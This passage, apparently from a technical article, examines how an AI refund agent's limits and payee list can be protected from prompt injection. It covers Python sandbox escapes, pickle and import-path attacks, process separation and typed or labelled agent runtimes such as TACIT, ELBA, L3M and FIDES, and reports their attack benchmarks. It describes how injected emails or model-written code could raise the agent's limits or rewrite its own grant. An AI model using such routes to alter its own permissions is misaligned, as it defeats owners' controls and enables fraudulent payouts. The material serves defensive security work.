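The second assignment shows why mangling can look like protection. Python does not mangle names outside a class, so this line creates a new attribute and leaves the real maximum at 1,000. But any code that uses the mangled name can change the real maximum. Mangling exists so that a subclass can define its own `__maximum` without overwriting the original, and the documentation describes the rules as "designed mostly to avoid accidents".

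Mangling doesn't protect the maximum from the refund agent's original `change_setting` tool either, because the model chooses which attribute the tool sets. An attacker who has read the source code can work out the mangled name, `_Settings__maximum`, and could raise the maximum by putting that name in an injected email.

### Frozen dataclasses and type hints

A dataclass is a class whose routine methods Python generates from a list of fields. The developer can ask for a frozen one:

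```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Settings:
    limit: int = 100

settings = Settings()
settings.limit = 5000               # raises an error
setattr(settings, "limit", 5000)    # raises the same error
settings = Settings(limit=5000)     # works
```

Smith warns in *dataclasses*, part of Python's official documentation, that truly immutable Python objects are impossible and that freezing a dataclass only emulates immutability. Freezing a dataclass adds two methods that raise an error when code tries to assign or delete a field. The class still inherits the ordinary assignment method that every Python class has. The constructor uses that method to fill in the fields, and any other code can call it too.

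The last line of the listing works without that trick because it rebinds the old name to a new object. Code in another module can do the same, since a module's global names are also writable attributes. Freezing, like `Final`, does not prevent changes to the contents of the payee set.

Freezing does stop `change_setting`, as the second error shows, so it is worth having against a call-level attacker.

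The hint `limit: int` has almost no effect at run time. It defines `limit` as a field, but apart from checking for two special markers, the dataclass code ignores the type. `Settings(limit=float("nan"))` runs without an error, and `refund` would then pay any amount to a listed payee because of the same NaN flaw as in ScopeGate. *Statically enforcing frozen data classes in Python* takes advantage of the difference between type checking and execution by making a class frozen for the type checker but mutable at run time, which avoids the slight slowdown of creating frozen objects.

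### A limit inside a closure

A developer could avoid attributes altogether by keeping the limit in a local variable:

```python
def make_limit():
    limit = 100                  # a local variable, not an attribute

    def read():
        return limit

    def change(value):
        nonlocal limit
        limit = value

    return read, change
```

The developer gives `read` to the refund tool and `change` to the owner's page. Each function is a closure, meaning it keeps access to a variable from the function that created it. In Scheme and E, two languages that capability researchers often use, other code can reach such a variable only by calling the functions, so `read` would be a capability to see the limit without changing it.

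In April 2005, members of python-dev, the Python developers' mailing list, debated whether this works in Python. Ka-Ping Yee argued that local variables are private even though attributes are not, and posted a function that wraps an object and exposes only the methods it is told to expose. In one example, Yee wrapped a counter so that other code could read its value but not increase it. Yee invited others to find ways around the wrapper.

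Calderone (2005), in *Security capabilities in Python*, changed the hidden counter with a few lines of code. A Python function is an object, and one of its attributes leads to the variables it has captured. Python's garbage collector tracks which objects refer to which so that it can free unused memory, and the garbage collector module makes this information available to any code. Calderone passed one of the wrapper's captured variables to the module, which returned the original counter. An ordinary assignment then changed the counter's value.

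Yee (2005) replied in the same thread that Python's restricted mode, which the example relied on, blocked access to the captured variables, but agreed that the garbage collector module "violates capability discipline" and that a secure program would have to forbid importing it. Current versions of Python have no restricted mode, so code that holds `read` can find the variable it captured and replace the limit.

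### Attempts at a restricted Python

Python once included two modules, rexec and Bastion, for running untrusted code. They had known holes, and a redesign of Python's classes opened more. Python's developers withdrew them in version 2.3 to avoid giving a false sense of security, according to the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*.

In 2009 a programmer known as tav tried to revive the idea with closures like Yee's. Python's creator, van Rossum (2009), brought the proposal to python-dev. According to tav, the interpreter needed only a six-line patch that hid two attributes. Greg Ewing doubted that anyone could be confident the patch was enough. He argued that a capability system should start with objects that can do nothing and add abilities one at a time, but Python's objects start with a huge number of them. He also warned about objects that come from untrusted code. In the refund agent, for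 example, an attacker's code could pass an amount whose comparison method always reports that it is below the limit.

When tav challenged other developers to break the sandbox, they soon did. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes three years of building on tav's work. Three months after release, someone found the first hole, a way to modify the table of built-in functions. Stinner blocked it, but someone found another route to the same table just afterwards. In a 2013 contest, attackers found two more holes in less than a day. One made Python print lines from any file on the disk in an error message. The other let them start from an error report and follow Python's record of function calls back to the trusted code's variables.

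Stinner concluded that the design itself was broken. The trusted base was the whole Python core, which has more than 126,000 lines of C in its two main directories. One bug anywhere in it could defeat the sandbox. The protections also made the sandbox impractical because they banned operations as basic as deleting an entry from a dictionary.

In *Challenge*, Ribbens (2016) tried a stricter rule, using a program that analysed untrusted source code before running it and rejected any code that used a name starting with an underscore. Two readers broke it within two hours. One used an attribute unknown to Ribbens, who had not used Python 3.5, the version that added it. Stinner (2016) then found that a standard library function would act as a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler had, by reading forbidden attributes for the untrusted code.

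Blocking features one by one keeps failing because ordinary programs need them. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) gives the example of turning text into executable code. A sandbox has to forbid this, but Python does it every time it imports a module from source, and there are too many indirect ways to reach it. The later discussion *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* considers running untrusted code in a second interpreter within the same process. Python's developers advise against this because the second interpreter can do everything the first can.

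RestrictedPython, a library that is still in use and had a new release in May 2026, lets a website's users add small scripts to the site. According to its documentation, it replaces Python's compiler function with one that accepts only a subset of the language, and it gives the script a short list of built-in functions. The developer can also supply guards that control how the script reads attributes, writes them and imports modules. If the refund agent ran model-written scripts this way, a guard could block `settings.limit = 5000`. However, the library's front page states that RestrictedPython "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment", and its guards do not apply to code that the program compiles in the ordinary way.

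### Code inside the agent's process

A code-level attacker can defeat a guard, a token object and a type hint in the same Python process. The refund guard is an ordinary object, so one assignment can replace its check with a function that always returns true:

```python
guard.decide = lambda name, value: True
```

Python has a built-in guard called an audit hook, a function that Python calls before sensitive operations such as opening a file. The hook can stop the operation by raising an error. Dower's proposal, which introduced audit hooks, specifies that nobody can remove them, but a 2021 comment on Python's bug tracker describes how code in the process could find the list of hooks and clear it. *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* later added a warning to the manual. The warning recommends writing security-sensitive hooks with Python's C interface, adding them before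 Python starts, and removing any module that can write to arbitrary memory.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records how a company trained a model. Its trusted Python functions run in the same interpreter as the user's code, and a dishonest user might want to alter the functions that keep the record. Before each call, the system checks a fingerprint of the function's compiled code. It also uses private copies of the function's global variables and default values, and rejects functions that use features such as `setattr`. Liu and Sharma call this a best-effort defence that makes tampering harder, and do not claim that it contains arbitrary code.

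Code can also find a token object without being passed a reference to it. In the capability version of the refund agent, only the owner's page receives the `LimitSetter`, but an attacker's code can find it with the garbage collector module, which can list most of the objects in the program. The attacker's code can then call `set`, or read the `_settings` attribute and assign the limit directly. It can just as easily copy a signed token in the same memory, or the key that signs it.

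An attacker's code can ignore type hints, because Python does not enforce them at runtime. If `write` checks types with `isinstance`, the attacker's code can replace `write`.

### From text to code

To do any of this by email, Ana needs some part of the agent that turns text into code or an assignment. `change_setting` is one example, and a developer can prevent this use of it by accepting only a short list of names, each with its own check. A tool that runs model-written Python inside the agent's process is more serious, because it gives anyone who can steer the model the power of a code-level attacker.

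The data library pandas has a harmless-looking function that calculates the result of a formula. A shop's agent might use it to add up an order. The developer can restrict which variables the formula may use, but Checkmarx's *The Glass Sandbox* demonstrates a formula that uses no variables and still runs a system command. The formula starts from an empty value, moves to the value's class, and continues through related classes until it reaches one that can load modules. The library's maintainers replied that they never designed the function as a safe sandbox. Checkmarx recommends a small parser that accepts only the operations the program needs, which for an order would be little more than addition and multiplication.

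Loading saved data can also run code. A file in pickle, Python's own format for storing objects, can specify functions for the program to call during loading. If the agent saves its memory as a pickle and the model has a general file tool, an attacker can use an injection to overwrite that file, and the functions it specifies will run when the agent next restarts. The agent should store such data as JSON, which contains only text, numbers and simple structures.

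Attackers can also exploit Python's import system. When a program imports a module by name, Python searches a list of folders and uses the first match. Dower notes that placing a file earlier in this search order makes it easy to change the code a program runs. For example, an injection could create a file called `random.py` in the agent's own folder, and the agent might load it instead of the standard module. A call-level attacker with a file tool may therefore need only one restart to become a code-level attacker.

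### Moving the state to another process

The operating system can enforce the boundary that Python lacks, because it normally stops one process from changing another's memory. The shop can move the settings into a separate service and leave the agent with a function that only sends requests:

```python
# In the agent's process
def refund(payee, amount):
    return service.ask({"action": "refund", "payee": payee, "amount": amount})

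# In the settings service
def handle(request):
    if request["action"] == "refund":
        return checked_refund(request["payee"], request["amount"])
    return "refused"
```

`checked_refund` is the original `refund` function, with the limit and the payee list stored beside it. If an attacker's code is running in the agent's process, there is no settings object there for it to change. The code can replace the agent's `refund` function and send any request, but the service still refuses a 4,800-dollar refund because the limit is 100. The separation leaves a code-level attacker with only the abilities of a call-level one, who can still get refunds of up to 100 dollars for people on the list.

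This works only if the bank credentials also move to the service. If the agent's process keeps them, an attacker's code can pay Ana directly and bypass the limit. The owner's page must also send its confirmations straight to the service, over a connection that the agent's process cannot use.

The service should run under its own operating-system account, because two processes under the same account can usually edit each other's files, and one can often attach a debugger to the other. The messages should be JSON, since loading pickles from the agent would let an attacker's code run inside the service, where the limit is now kept. The service also has to check that the amount is an ordinary number, because type hints in the agent's code do not constrain what the service receives.

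A developer can also move the untrusted code instead of the settings. PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, has a sandbox that runs untrusted code in a subprocess with no direct input or output. The subprocess sends each input or output request through a pipe to an outer process, which decides whether to carry it out. Limits on memory and processor time also stop the code from exhausting the machine. An agent that runs model-written scripts could use both kinds of separation.

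Stinner eventually recommended an external sandbox around the whole Python process. Coghlan (2013), another Python developer, went further and trusted only operating-system mechanisms. These have bugs too, and Ribbens expected that someone who could run arbitrary code on a machine would get past them. Ribbens was more willing to trust a restricted Python inside an operating-system sandbox, where an attacker would have to break both.

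Separation makes programs harder to write. Functions in the same process can pass each other any object, but an object sent between processes has to be converted into bytes and back. Stinner found that this made it very hard to share objects with sandboxed code, and that errors inside the sandbox became harder to trace. The refund service avoids most of this trouble because each request contains only a name and a number.

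### Java, Scala, Rust and Haskell

Other languages do enforce private fields, but each has features that get around them. Developers who need a firm guarantee use a subset of the language that leaves those features out:

| Language | How to hide the limit | What gets around it | How a safe subset prevents this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | a private field | reflection, native code | Joe-E allows only approved library methods |
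| Scala | a private field | Java's reflection, unchecked casts | Scala's experimental safe mode rejects both |
| Rust | a private field in a module | `unsafe` blocks | a compiler setting forbids them |
| Haskell | a constructor that the module does not export | functions such as `unsafeCoerce` | Safe Haskell refuses to import modules that offer them |

A Java program can use reflection to look up classes and fields by name while it runs, and to switch off the access check on a private field. Since Java 9, developers have been able to protect the settings by putting them in a named module that does not open its contents to reflection. Programs that don't use named modules get no such protection for their own classes.

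Java also had an in-process sandbox, the Security Manager, which was supposed to let a program run untrusted code safely. Coghlan cited the many vulnerabilities in Java's virtual machine as evidence of how hard this is. Java's developers marked the Security Manager for removal in Java 17 and disabled it permanently in Java 24.

Unsafe features are easier to find in Rust and Haskell than in Python. Rust code has to mark them with the word `unsafe`, and Haskell code has to import them from particular modules. But the Rust setting that bans `unsafe` covers only the package that uses it, so a library the program depends on can still contain `unsafe` blocks. Safe Haskell has a comparable exception for modules that their authors label "Trustworthy". These may use unsafe features internally, and the developer who imports them has to decide whether to believe the label. In both languages, the trusted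 base therefore includes some libraries as well as the compiler.

A safe subset has to restrict libraries even when they contain no unsafe code. On Linux, a process can change its own memory by writing to a special file, so a program with unrestricted file access may be able to overwrite a private field in any of these languages. Joe-E blocks this kind of access by banning most of Java's standard library.

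Python is harder to reduce to a safe subset because its introspection features are part of every object, and ordinary libraries depend on them. Participants in the subinterpreter discussion attributed this to Python's "consenting adults" principle, the assumption that developers behave reasonably. They contrasted Python with JavaScript, whose designers expected it to run hostile code from web pages. One participant thought it feasible to sandbox the Python language, but only with a different, less capable interpreter.

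The subsets of Java, Scala, Rust and Haskell protect a private field only from code that has passed their checks, not from a compiled library that an attacker loads into the process. When an agent writes its own programs, the surrounding software can run these checks on each program before executing it.

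## Type-checking the code that the agent writes

Most agents let the model ask for one tool call at a time. In some newer designs the model answers with a short program that combines several calls, and the surrounding software compiles this program before running it:

1. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of functions with their types.
2. The model writes a program that uses these functions.
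3. A compiler checks the program.
4. If the compiler finds an error, the software sends the error message to the model, which tries again. No part of the rejected program has run.
5. If the program passes, the software runs it and adds the result to the context.

Suppose the refund agent works this way, and its list has functions for reading emails and paying refunds but none for changing the limit. If Ana's email causes the model to write `set_limit(5000)`, the compiler reports that no such function exists, and the limit stays at 100.

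When a developer writes the code, type checking mainly catches honest mistakes. When an agent writes it, the model may be following an attacker's instructions, so the compiler also has to reject anything that would let a program bypass its types. Python offers too many ways to bypass them. The systems below use Scala, Haskell and Lean.

### Capture sets in TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which runs model-written programs in Scala 3. TACIT is an MCP server, so an existing agent can connect to it without changes. The programs can affect files, other programs and the network only through a small library of capabilities, which are object references like the `LimitSetter` described earlier.

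TACIT relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala that records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. This list is the capture set. If `setter` is a capability to change the refund limit, the compiler gives these two functions different types:

```scala
val greet = (name: String) => s"Dear $name"   // String -> String
val raise = (n: Int) => setter.set(n)         // Int ->{setter} Unit
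```

The capture set of `greet` is empty, which makes it a pure function. It can compute a result but cannot change anything outside itself. A value with a smaller capture set is acceptable wherever a larger one is allowed. If *T*^{*a*} is the type *T* with capture set {*a*} and <: means "is a subtype of", then

*T* <: *T*^{*a*} <: *T*^{*a*, *b*}.

With ordinary object capabilities, a reviewer has to follow references through the code to find out what a function can affect. Capture checking puts this information in the function's type, so a library can require a pure function as an argument.

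### Classified data

TACIT uses pure functions to keep secrets from the agent's own model, which may run on a cloud provider's computers. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The program cannot take the text out. It can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function and wraps the result again.

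If the program prints a wrapped value, the model receives a row of asterisks while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. The program can also send wrapped text to a trusted local model, whose answer comes back wrapped. An agent can therefore summarise a confidential contract without its main model reading it. An ordinary sandbox cannot guarantee this, because it would let the program both read the contract and contact the cloud model, and a program that can do both can leak the contract.

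A developer could use the same wrapper to protect privileged state by wrapping untrusted input instead of secrets:

```scala
val email: Classified[String] = readEmail()

email.map(text => text.length)               // accepted: a pure function
email.map(text => setter.set(5000))          // rejected: it uses setter
setter.set(email.map(text => text.length))   // rejected: still wrapped
```

A number from Ana's email then cannot become the limit, even in a program that holds `setter`. The email also cannot influence the agent's model, which never receives it. But the owner's request to add a supplier's address from an email would fail too. To allow it, the developer needs an endorsement function, which unwraps the address after the owner has approved it. In Odersky and colleagues' design, `Classified` has a function that unwraps values, but calling it requires a capability that the agent does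 not have.

### Capabilities that end with a block

Capture sets also limit how long a program can use a capability. Suppose a function called `withSetter` creates a `LimitSetter`, passes it to a block of code, and disables it when the block ends. A program might try to keep the permission by returning a function that uses it:

```scala
val later = withSetter { setter =>
  () => setter.set(5000)       // rejected
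}
```

The returned function's type, `() ->{setter} Unit`, refers to the name `setter`, which exists only inside the block. The type has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. TACIT's functions that grant access to files, the network and other programs all follow this pattern. A capability from one conversation turn is therefore unavailable in the next, while a `Classified` value remains available and stays wrapped.

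### Safe mode and run-time checks

A type cast could make the compiler forget that a function uses `setter`. TACIT therefore compiles the model's code in Scala's safe mode, which imposes six restrictions:

1. The code may not use unchecked type casts or unchecked pattern matches.
2. It may not use the module that switches off capture tracking.
3. It may not use the annotation that silences the compiler's warnings about unchecked code.
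4. It may not use reflection.
5. The compiler must track capabilities, changes to mutable data, and values that may be null.
6. The code may use global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves.

Some checks depend on facts that the compiler does not have. The type of a file capability does not list the permitted paths, so the library checks at run time that each path is inside the granted folder. It also checks network addresses and command names against lists of permitted ones. TACIT handles exceptions at run time too, because an error message could carry secret text out of a pure function. Safe mode cannot ban exceptions, since even a division by zero causes one, so TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values that it can wrap.

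### What the tests of TACIT measured

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, such as API keys. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be an administrator. This gave 131 trials for each model, with and without the `Classified` wrapper.

With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output in any trial. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without, partly because the unprotected agent sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

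These trials measure only secrecy. An attack that made the agent overwrite an ordinary file would have counted as a success for the defence, as long as no secret appeared in the output.

The AgentDojo benchmark also covers unauthorised actions, and its simulated bank has tools for sending money and changing the user's password. Odersky and colleagues connected all four AgentDojo settings to TACIT and ran about 950 attack trials with each of two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The tools returned emails, web pages and reviews in `Classified` wrappers, so the injected text did not reach the model that chose the actions. The benchmark recorded one successful attack. The user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in that hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and the benchmark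 counted the mention of the other hotel as a success.

Writing typed programs hardly affected how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. The table compares ordinary tool calls with TACIT-style programs on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs:

| Model | Airline | Shop | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | not tested |
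| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 43.3% → 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | not tested |

On τ²-bench, the compiler rejected between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs, depending on the model and setting, and the model usually fixed them in one or two attempts. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For example, models often wrote prices such as "$50" inside Scala strings, where a dollar sign marks the start of a variable.

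### ELBA and the expected result type

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, which uses Haskell. In Haskell, the result of a pure computation has an ordinary type such as `Int`, while a program that reads files or contacts the network has a type that includes `IO`. When a developer calls the model from ELBA, the type of the expected result serves as the policy. If the developer asks for an `Int`, the compiler rejects any program that deletes files while calculating it.

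A useful agent needs some effects, so the developer can define a new type that allows only those. The refund agent might have this interface:

```haskell
readEmails :: RefundIO [Email]
payRefund  :: Order -> RefundIO ()
setLimit   :: Admitted -> OwnerIO ()

agent tools "Answer today's emails" :: RefundIO ()
```

The last line prompts the model to write a program of type `RefundIO ()`, which may read emails and pay refunds. A program that calls `setLimit` or Haskell's standard function for writing files does not have this type. The developer keeps the constructor of `RefundIO` private so that the model's program cannot wrap other effects in that type. ELBA can also compile the program as Safe Haskell, which excludes functions that hide an effect inside an apparently pure value.

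ELBA also uses opaque types to control which values a program may write. For example, one of Zhou and colleagues' agents compiles bibliographies. Its function for adding an entry to the file accepts only `Trusted` values, which come only from a function that fetches entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The model can therefore choose and sort entries but cannot invent them.

In a test on 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). An ordinary agent that wrote citations from web searches and its own memory got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The test involved no attacker. However, it measures whether an agent writes unauthorised data, which is closer to protecting privileged state than what a secrecy test measures.

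A model-written program can itself call the model, for instance to decide what to do after reading a search result. Haskell infers the inner call's expected type from the surrounding code, so inside a `RefundIO` program, a sub-agent's program must be a `RefundIO` program or something more restricted. The type therefore limits the sub-agent's privileges without a capability token. For example, the parent could ask for a plain `Bool`, which would leave the sub-agent unable to affect anything.

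Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call a model. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary Haskell function that requests code, checks it and runs it. This function follows the same type rules as any other, whatever code the model returns. The generated code may itself call the model, so the proof uses induction on how deeply the calls are nested.

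### Label checks in LIO

A rule of "no access" is too strict for an agent that may change the limit in some circumstances. ELBA can instead use LIO, an existing Haskell library that attaches labels to data. While a program runs, LIO keeps a current label that records which sources have influenced the program. If the program reads Ana's email and then tries to write to the limit, LIO raises an error because the current label doesn't meet the requirement for that write.

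LIO makes this comparison at run time. The compiler only ensures that the program performs every effect through LIO, so that no write avoids the check. A program can therefore compile and still stop after sending only some of its messages.

A program can avoid lowering its own label by giving the email to a sub-agent, which runs in a separate computation and returns a sealed, labelled answer. The program can then pass the answer, without reading it, to a tool that checks the label.

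### Forced injections

Zhou and colleagues evaluated ELBA with LIO policies on AgentDojo's Slack setting, where an attack might make the agent send a message or post to a web page. The four models resisted all 105 attacks even without the policies, so this test could not show whether the policies helped. The researchers then simulated a model that always obeys an injection by deleting a sub-agent's real task whenever it received text containing the attack, which left the attacker's text as its only instructions.

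They ran the 105 attacks seven times, which gave 735 trials for each model. ELBA with policies resisted all 735 for every model:

| Model | Attacks resisted without policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 494 | 294 |

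The benchmark scored 29 of the protected trials as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found that no data had leaked and no forbidden action had followed.

This test measures unauthorised actions and is stronger evidence than a test in which the model might have ignored the attack. But the policies also blocked many legitimate actions. The agents completed 67% to 76% of their tasks without policies and 40% to 48% with them.

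With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model. CaMeL, whose model writes the whole program before reading untrusted data, completed 4 to 6. This is a small sample, but the gap was similar in the 105 trials with direct attacks, where ELBA completed 43 to 52 tasks and CaMeL 23 to 30. ELBA can write new code after reading data, but that explains only part of the gap, because the two systems also enforce different policies. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mostly because of extra calls to the model. Compiler errors added little time, with an average of 0.13 retries per run.

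### Rejecting the whole program

A program that fails halfway can leave privileged state half-changed. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. The model's code subtracts the 50 but then returns text. Python would change the balance before any check caught the error. LACUNA compiles the whole program before running it and rejects it, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. This protects only against errors that the compiler can find, since an accepted program may still crash between two writes.

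LACUNA comes from the same laboratory as TACIT and treats each request to the model as a gap in a Scala program. The model fills the gap with code that may use any name in scope there, so those names are the agent's permissions. If a developer leaves the refund limit in a mutable variable that is in scope, the model can write `limit = 5000` and the compiler will accept it.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the AgentDojo benchmark. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed during attacks and the number of successful attacks. Each row covers about 950 trials. The figures for CaMeL come from its developers.

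| Model | System | Banking | Office work | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
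| o4-mini | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

With o4-mini, TACIT's task completion was almost 29 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on office work and 21 points lower on Slack, although Odersky and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Zhao and colleagues attribute attacks like the eight that succeeded against LACUNA to misuse of capabilities the agent needed for its real task. The type system cannot distinguish an injected message from a legitimate one if the program is allowed to send both.

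Some models also struggle to write valid programs. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for LACUNA in τ²-bench's shop setting. It rejected 3.2% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's programs in the shop setting and 89% in a telecoms setting. DeepSeek solved 76.0% of all τ²-bench tasks with LACUNA, compared with 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This is a substantial drop, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". TACIT's small gains on the same benchmark therefore do not show that every typed interface avoids reducing task performance.

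### L3M's effect tokens

None of these experiments tested attacks on an agent's own limits or permission settings. L3M, an agent runtime from Amazon, explicitly protects both (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026, *L3M*). It is written in Lean, a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs.

An L3M agent has a grant, a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each permission in the grant, and every function that affects the outside world requires the matching token. A network token, for example, contains the list of hosts that the agent may contact. Tokens have private constructors, as `Admitted` does. Each time developers build L3M, a separate checker examines the compiled code and rejects any code that constructs a token outside that token's module. It also rejects direct file writes in any module that isn't on a short list of trusted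 modules.

The agent can add to its tools by writing a Lean program, which L3M checks and loads at the next start. The program's type lists the kinds of effect it uses, so a person can tell what it might affect without reading the rest. The program receives only tokens that the agent already holds. If the refund agent had no token for the limit, no program it wrote could change the limit either.

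Loading these programs carries its own risk, because Lean can execute code while compiling a file. L3M therefore checks the source's structure and refuses dangerous constructs before compiling it. Eisenach and colleagues have not proved that a malicious file cannot affect the computer during loading.

The proofs cover individual checks. They show that an agent cannot issue a grant to itself, that a new sub-agent's grant cannot exceed its parent's, and that the file tools refuse every path in the folder that holds the grant. The build process prevents forged tokens, but there is no proof that it always does. The claim that the checks together make the runtime safe is supported only by argument and tests.

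The grant is no longer protected if the owner gives the agent the "wild" permission, which includes an unsandboxed shell. A hijacked model could then rewrite its own grant with one command, and only a review of that command could stop it. Even without this permission, an agent may edit its own copy of its instructions, which L3M loads at the next start. An injection could therefore add instructions that persist after the session, although they would not give the agent new permissions.

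Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent can do with restricted tools. They used 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with Claude Opus 5 and three attempts per task:

| Agent | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tools that it can undo or that a token limits | 27.0% |
| The same, without self-written programs | 24.3% |

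Without the shell, L3M succeeded on about a third fewer tasks. It trails Claude Code by a larger margin, partly because its developers have not yet tuned it. These tests measured usefulness and included no attacks.

### What a well-typed program can still do

Most types in these systems restrict a value's form but not its content. TACIT's airline interface has a function that sends a customer a compensation certificate. It accepts any text as the customer's ID and any whole number as the amount, so the compiler accepts a program that sends a huge certificate to the wrong person. LACUNA's example memory tool accepts any text, so a program that stores a false memory also passes the type check. Zhao and colleagues suggest refinement types, which can restrict a value's content as well as its form. Such a type could enforce a maximum refund of 100 dollars, but it could not check whether Ana's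 order arrived broken.

The compiler also cannot control other programs that the agent starts. TACIT's library checks only that the command is on a permitted list, and Odersky and colleagues recommend limiting this list to specific safe commands such as `git diff` and `sbt`, a build tool for Scala. Even these can be dangerous, as Commey's attack through `git diff` showed. A build tool runs instructions from the project's files, which the agent may be able to edit. L3M reduces this danger for some builds by having a person approve the exact contents of the build file, and any later edit cancels the approval. Odersky and colleagues also recommend adding a sandbox around TACIT.

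Part of the trusted base is library code that the compiler does not fully check. A developer can mark a Scala module as safe by hand, which exempts it from safe mode's restrictions. This is reasonable for a cache that stores the results of pure functions, because the cache changes its own memory but nothing else that a program can detect. But if the developer is wrong about a module, every program that uses it loses safe mode's guarantee. Machine-checked proofs cover the core of Scala's capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees.

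Finally, a program can reveal information through its running time. If a pure function takes longer when a secret begins with a particular letter, an attacker who can measure the delay learns something about the secret. Running time can also let untrusted input affect privileged state. If a pure function never finishes on one of Ana's emails, the program never reaches a later line that lowers the refund limit. Even if the developer stops the program after a minute, the email has still determined whether the limit changed, which noninterference forbids.

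## Tracking trust labels through the agent

When the shop's owner asks the agent to add a supplier's address from an email, a forged address can get past a guard, a capability token and an ordinary type checker. All three can confirm that the agent may write to the payee list, but none records where the address came from.

Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching a label to each piece of data that enters the agent, carrying the label along as the agent computes with the data, and checking the label when the agent tries to write.

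### How labels combine

The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes their order as T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. A set of labels with an order like this is called a lattice. When a computation combines several inputs, its result is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. For inputs with labels *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ, the result has the label

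*ℓ*₁ ⊔ *ℓ*₂ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ,

which is T if every input is T, and U otherwise. The check at a protected field allows a write only if the label is T.

```python
class Labelled:
    def __init__(self, value, trusted):
        self.value = value
        self.trusted = trusted

def combine(function, *inputs):           # the result's label depends on every input
    result = function(*[x.value for x in inputs])
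    return Labelled(result, all(x.trusted for x in inputs))

def add_payee(address):                   # the check at the write
    if not address.trusted:
        return "refused"
    settings.payees.add(address.value)
```

The program labels the supplier's email U when it arrives. The address is computed from this untrusted input, so it is also labeled U, and `add_payee` rejects it. If the owner types the address instead, it is labeled T and the write succeeds.

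The same rule stops Ana. The model computed the 5,000 in its tool call from a context that contained her email, so the number has the label U and cannot become the limit, even though nothing about the number itself connects it to an email.

Labels can also protect secrets. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Priya emails Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, emails Alex to ask about them. Each email's label lists the people allowed to read it. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so Alex's agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex.

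### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied these rules to an agent called FIDES. Its context has a label that combines the labels of all the messages in it, and whatever the model generates receives that label. With nothing more, one untrusted email would make every later action untrusted, just as a fence removes tools after the first untrusted read. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the model:

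1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field.
2. If a field is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context therefore stays trusted.
3. The model proposes a tool call, in which it can use variable names as arguments.
4. FIDES replaces the names with the stored values. The call has the label of the context, and each argument has its own label.
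5. The policy engine checks these labels, and then runs the tool or blocks it.

Sometimes the model's next step depends on what a variable contains. The model can call `inspect`, which adds the contents to its context and makes the context untrusted. Or it can call `query_llm`, which sends the variable and a question to a second model that has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable with the label U, so the first model can use it without reading it.

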